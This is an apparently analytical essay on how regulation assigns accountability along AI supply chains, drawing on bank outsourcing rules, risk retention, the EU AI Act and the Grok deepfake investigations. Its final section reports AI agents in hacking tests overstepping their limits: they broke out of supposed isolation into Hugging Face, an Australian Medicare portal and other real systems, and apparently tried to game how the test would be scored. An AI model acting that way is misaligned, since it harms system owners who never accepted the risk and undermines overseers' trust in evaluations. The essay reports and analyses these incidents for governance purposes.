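US regulators have relied more on guidance to the banks. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. Under this guidance, using a third party does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance covers planning, vetting the supplier, contracting, monitoring and termination, and calls for more scrutiny of more important services.

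In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk that told banks to validate models bought from vendors, even though the banks might not see the code. Banks were to ask the vendor for test results and evidence of how it had developed the model. If secrecy prevented a full review, they were to rely more on their own tests, such as varying the inputs and comparing predictions with what later happened. They also needed a plan in case the vendor's model became unavailable.

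Those methods suit the triage chain well. The hospital can't inspect the model's parameters, but it can change a patient's age in a test note and see whether the suggested urgency changes sensibly. The methods are weaker for a generative model than for the credit scores banks traditionally bought, because a credit score is usually calculated from a fixed list of inputs, while the contents of a nurse's note vary.

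Guidance of this kind also depends on a supervisor who will examine the work. US banking agencies can examine services that other companies perform for banks under the Bank Service Company Act. Synapse shows that this legal power is of limited use if nobody reconciles the records in time.

### Keeping a share of the risk

Finance has another way to influence firms that pass their work down a chain. Before the 2008 crisis, many American lenders sold mortgages soon after making them. Other firms bundled the loans and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' repayments. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to check whether the borrower could repay it.

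In response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required *risk retention*. The firm that organises such a sale generally has to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and can't immediately sell or hedge it. The firm may keep a slice of every security or hold the part that takes losses first, and this choice greatly affects its incentives.

Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans with expected losses of $2 million. Better checks on borrowers would cost $300,000 and halve those losses.

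| What the firm keeps | Its expected loss without the checks | What the checks save it | Worth $300,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | No |
| 5% of every security | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The first $5 million of losses | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |

The table assumes that losses stay below $5 million and that buyers don't pay more for well-checked loans. A firm holding the first losses has a strong reason to check borrowers, but investors bear any losses above $5 million.

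Evidence that selling loans weakened lenders' checks on borrowers is substantial but disputed. In 2010, the economists Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig compared subprime borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620, above which loans were easier to sell. Borrowers just above the line defaulted more often than those just below it, despite having almost the same credit scores. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later argued that lenders had adopted 620 as a cutoff for closer screening for other reasons, so the gap didn't show that selling loans had weakened the checks.

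Craig Furfine studied the retention rule using loans on commercial property. After the rule took effect, loans intended for sale had higher interest rates, were smaller relative to the property's value and had more income available to cover repayments. This suggests that the rule made lending safer but more expensive. The study doesn't show how the loans would perform in a severe crisis.

The rule also doesn't cover much of what it was originally meant to cover. It exempts home loans that meet certain standards, and securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while those companies remain under government control. In 2018, a federal appeals court exempted managers who buy corporate loans on the open market, because a firm can't "retain" a risk it never held. Regulators writing an equivalent rule for AI would also have to decide which firms transfer a risk and which only arrange for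 others to use a product.

One possible version would make the triage developer pay the first €200,000 of each year's valid injury claims linked to its model, and ban it from recovering the money from the software company through an indemnity. The developer would then gain from telling its customer about the missed heart attacks. But it might also raise its prices or refuse to serve hospitals, because it would bear losses from products it couldn't inspect. Injuries can also be harder to trace than missed mortgage payments, which appear in a lender's accounts, and the developer would pay nothing for an injury that nobody connected with the software.

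### Where nobody at the end holds a licence

The rule that a bank stays responsible for what it outsources depends on the wider system of bank regulation. A bank needs permission to operate, holds capital against losses, submits to inspections and names the managers in charge. A regulator can impose conditions or withdraw permission before customers suffer a loss. The same rule would have much less regulatory support if it applied to an employer using recruitment software, because nobody needs a licence to hire staff.

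A hospital falls between these cases. The Care Quality Commission can inspect an English hospital and restrict its services, so a health regulator could require the hospital to name an executive responsible for the triage assistant, keep copies of the assistant's records and practise working without it. Small clinics would struggle to audit a developer on their own, but they could share tests or rely on a common examiner. Much of the banking approach could apply to health care without a new licensing system.

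For recruitment software, the law could still hold the employer responsible for discrimination, as existing laws often do. But a small employer may use the software twice a year and have no specialist staff. Inspecting every employer regularly would cost too much, and the supplier would see patterns across thousands of applications that no customer could see. The law would therefore have to rely more on requiring the supplier to test for bias, keep records and report problems. A regulator could begin with suppliers above a certain size, much as the critical third parties regime begins with firms whose failure would affect many others.

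Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about AI in general. Where the greatest risks lie in the underlying models, they expect supplier licensing, model certification and incident reporting to matter more than audits of the companies that use an API. They still give application developers and users some responsibility. The argument is convincing for faults that spread from a model to all its customers, but certifying the model would not stop an employer from using it for a job it was never tested on.

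Reed and colleagues prefer to keep the regulated user primarily responsible. This would benefit Microsoft, which funded their research, though their proposals would also increase supervision of large suppliers. Their approach has an obvious starting point in banking, where the bank is the regulated user, but not when a person asks a general chatbot what to do with a pension and follows the answer.

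Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that formal compensation routes won't apply. British financial law mostly regulates particular activities, so a company may need permission to give regulated advice but not to offer a general tool that influences the same decision. If a bank's adviser recommends an unsuitable pension, the customer can complain to the bank and then to an ombudsman, but a chatbot user who suffers the same loss may only be able to sue a developer that never promised to act as an adviser.

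Mills wants the FCA to examine these tools within three to six months and decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary of regulation, or make no change. A licensing rule could apply only when a developer promotes its tool for investment decisions, connects it to users' accounts or lets it move their savings. The developer would then have chosen to enter a regulated activity, and the regulator could supervise it before users lost money. Licensing every general chatbot as a financial adviser would be excessive, since most conversations have nothing to do with money.

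## When one firm builds the model, the product and the service

The company behind a general chatbot often trains the model, builds the app and runs the service, so it has no integrator or deployer to share its duties. The triage chain could end up the same way if the developer bought the software company and opened its own emergency clinics. A patient whose heart attack the assistant missed would then have one company to sue, and an investigator could get the nurse's note, the hidden instructions and the model version all from that company. The company would also keep the whole gain from safer care, which is why the single firm in Laufer and colleagues' game invests more in safety than two separate firms do.

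Some gaps would remain even if one firm built the model, the product and the service. TSB didn't adequately check a supplier in its own group, and the 2003 blackout exposed poor communication between FirstEnergy's own departments.

The merger would also remove an outside critic of the model. An independent software company can test the model, complain about it or buy a different one. If the same people worked for the developer, they would have to persuade their own managers, and outsiders might never hear about the disagreement.

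### Who supervises an integrated product in the EU

The AI Act treats many integrated products as a separate category. The European Commission's *Article 75* page sets out the rule as amended in July 2026. The AI Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking (broadly, a corporate group), developed both the model and the system
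- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine

National authorities supervise most other systems. They also keep four kinds of system that would otherwise belong to the first group:

1. systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
2. systems used in critical infrastructure
3. certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
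4. systems used in the administration of justice

The European Parliament and Council made these exceptions mainly because some areas already have specialist supervisors. So if the triage assistant is a medical device, a national authority would supervise it even after the developer bought the software company.

The argument for central supervision is that the AI Office already has sole charge of general-purpose models, so it can examine a model and the product built on it together. However, its authority covers a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, which excludes most organisations that use the product.

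The AI Office will need enough experts to do this work. Under the July amendments, the Commission should give it adequate staff and money, but the EU's budget process determines the amounts. A lot depends on one supervisor's judgement, as with consolidated supervision in banking.

### The same hiring tool from two companies

Suppose a developer sells employers a tool, built on its own model, that ranks job applicants. An independent company sells an equivalent tool that uses the same model through an API. Both tools are high-risk, and from December 2027 both makers will have the same duties as providers, but their supervision will differ.

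| | Developer's tool | Independent company's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the tool's maker | AI Office | National authority |
| Authority over the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Authority over employers who use the tool | National authority | National authority |
| What the tool's maker can learn about the model | Everything the developer knows, if its departments share it | What the developer documents or agrees to disclose |
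| Who receives the maker's report of a serious incident | AI Office, which must promptly inform a national authority | National authority |
| Separate report about the model | To the AI Office, if the model has systemic risk | To the AI Office from the developer, if the model has systemic risk |

Suppose that in March 2028 a German authority receives evidence that both tools rank women below equally qualified men. The authority can investigate the independent company at once. If it can't finish because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

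For the developer's tool, the German authority must send the AI Office a reasoned request that describes the facts and the suspected breach. The AI Office must reply without undue delay, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act. The German authority might wait until July to learn whether anyone would investigate. An investigation by the AI Office should be better informed, because the same officials could examine both the tool and the model.

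Neither arrangement puts the whole chain under one authority. When the independent company makes the tool, one authority supervises the model and another supervises the tool. When the developer makes the tool, the same authority supervises both, but national authorities supervise the employers who use it. That second division would matter if the bias came partly from how employers described their vacancies, because the evidence would be in the employers' files.

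If the developer bought the independent company, the AI Office would also take over supervision of that company's tool, even if the software stayed the same. If the developer rebuilt its own tool on a rival's model, a national authority would normally take over supervision.

### The case for value-chain neutrality

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object to laws that assume a single structure for the AI value chain. Under their principle of *value-chain neutrality*, regulation should not favour one way of organising the work over another unless a more important goal, such as accountability, justifies it.

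Their main reason is that AI supply chains change faster than statutes. Companies combine several models in one product and often get them through platforms such as Microsoft's, which listed more than 1,700 models. An agent may switch between high-risk and ordinary tasks within hours. Legal roles are meant to clarify who is accountable, but they will obscure this if a firm can't tell which role it has.

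Meyers and colleagues accept fixed roles before a product's release, because at that stage one company can lead the compliance work while others help. After release, harm may come from something nobody expected, and they think fixed roles encourage firms to defend themselves and blame each other. They would instead make each firm responsible for ensuring that every firm in the chain, itself included, has the information it needs to answer for its part. A regulator or user could then turn to any of them.

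They also propose a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on those for software vulnerabilities and aviation safety. The makers of the two hiring tools could use it to learn from each other's failures. But Meyers and colleagues note that firms may be partners at one stage and competitors at another. If the independent company reports a fault in the model, it might reveal its own tool's weaknesses to the developer, which sells a rival tool. A neutral body could reduce this problem by passing on the details without naming the company that reported it.

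The paper itself gives a good argument for fixed roles, which is that a company with primary responsibility has a strong incentive to make the others cooperate. If a regulator can turn to any of them, each may wait for another to act. During the 2014 911 outage in the United States, several companies had signs of trouble, but for hours none put the signs together. Meyers and colleagues also note that the Act's rules on sharing information after release don't specify what happens to a firm that shares nothing.

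Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the CERRE project, sell other companies' models as well as their own and could benefit from flexible roles. The principle is still useful for testing new laws, because it would guard against rules that only an integrated firm could meet. Such rules would revive Bell's old argument for controlling the whole network. The principle is a more convincing argument for having everyone share information than for leaving nobody in charge of an investigation.

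### Regulating the developer as a company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, proposes basing regulation on the company instead of the model or its use. Its sample wording would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. A regulator could then examine the company's activities as a whole, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI.

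Some argue that rules based on a model's properties go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation after it receives a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it.

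A developer can also create dangers that don't belong to any single model. It might let a foreign government steal its methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be more dangerous together than either is alone. Regulating how a model is used would miss risks that arise during training, before anyone uses it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, whereas pills that have left the factory don't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. A hosted model is closer to the bank's product, because customers depend on what the developer does every day.

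One objection is that a developer could escape the rules by dividing itself, for example by splitting $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and company law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few developers work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models, which would allow a company well below the threshold to release a harmful one. They admit they have no very good answer. Their approach would also leave out the independent hiring company, which might spend only $5 million a year. But they don't intend it to replace every other rule, so this omission limits the proposal's reach but doesn't undermine it.

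A spending threshold determines which companies to regulate, but not what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from public disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations, but take no position on most of them.

### What happened with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X had used Grok on its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). X and xAI, the company that provides the standalone Grok service, had the same owner, so neither could plausibly claim that an unrelated supplier had withheld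 information from it.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, X must identify and reduce the serious risks of its own service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed its chatbot, Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could overlook Grok because it chose what the reports covered.

Grok's owner also seems to have put little work into safety. Internal documents reportedly show that the chatbot's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. Owning the model, the product and the service gave the company access to the relevant information, but it still had to pay people to look for problems and act on them.

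Regulators responded quickly at first. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January to establish whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks and submitted a report before adding the relevant functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

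In Britain, Ofcom's powers over X and Grok differed even though the two services had the same owner. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers illegal images that users share on X. The Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see them. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate the companies behind both services, because data-protection law applies when people's photographs are used to develop and run Grok.

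X said in January that it had added safeguards. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom then arranged its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed *Wired*'s finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website.

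Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content but had not issued provisional findings. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome of the Commission's investigation in early December.

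Single ownership made it easy to decide whom to investigate, but the investigations still didn't reach a decision quickly. There is no comparable case with separate owners, so it is impossible to tell whether separate ownership would have made them take longer.

Both versions of Grok should fall under the AI Office's supervision for the EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images, because one is part of a very large platform and the other runs on its owner's model. But the European Parliament and Council made a platform's own risk assessment the starting point for examining AI built into it. If the platform leaves its chatbot out of that assessment, as X did, supervision starts from an incomplete document, though the AI Office can still investigate on its own initiative.

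The Commission may also be unable to use some of the information it holds. Under the July amendments, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act could therefore hold evidence about Grok that the AI Office can't use.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

A developer that tests its own agents may supply the model, design the test and judge the result. In July 2026, OpenAI was running such a test of hacking ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

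OpenAI was easy to identify as the responsible company because it had built the agents and was running them. Nobody had to compare three firms' logs to find out whose layer had failed, as they would in the triage chain. But Hugging Face had no part in the test, had not accepted the risk, and couldn't inspect OpenAI's precautions in advance.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to the technology publication *Information Age*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have known about the breach for part of that time, but the government could not check what the agent had reached, or whether the same weakness was still open, until it learned of the breach.

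Like the Medicare breach, other incidents became public late. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Publishing them helped other developers and regulators, but several months is a long wait for a company whose systems an agent has entered.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its own models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found fault with the models' behaviour as well as the set-up, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident.

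If one firm had supplied the model and another the test environment, each could have blamed the other. A company that supplies both can't do this, but it can still choose which of its own mistakes to emphasise. It might prefer to describe a configuration error, which it can fix in a day, rather than a fault in a model it is about to sell. Anthropic's willingness to criticise its models counts in its favour. Any company's account of its own mistakes would be easier to trust if an outside investigator had a right to the original records.

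These incidents are also the best evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Rules about products may not apply to a test that a developer runs before release. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. The Commission may disagree, since Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A law that covered the developer as a company could set rules for tests directly, unlike the general state laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. For example, it could require staff outside the test team to confirm that the agents can't reach the internet.

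Such a law could also protect people who have no contract with the developer. Reporting to a regulator within 15 days doesn't ensure that the owner of a breached system hears about it. The law could separately require the developer to warn the owner as soon as it has good reason to think that one of its agents has got into the system, even if it doesn't yet know how. American 911 providers have a similar duty to warn call centres quickly of an outage.
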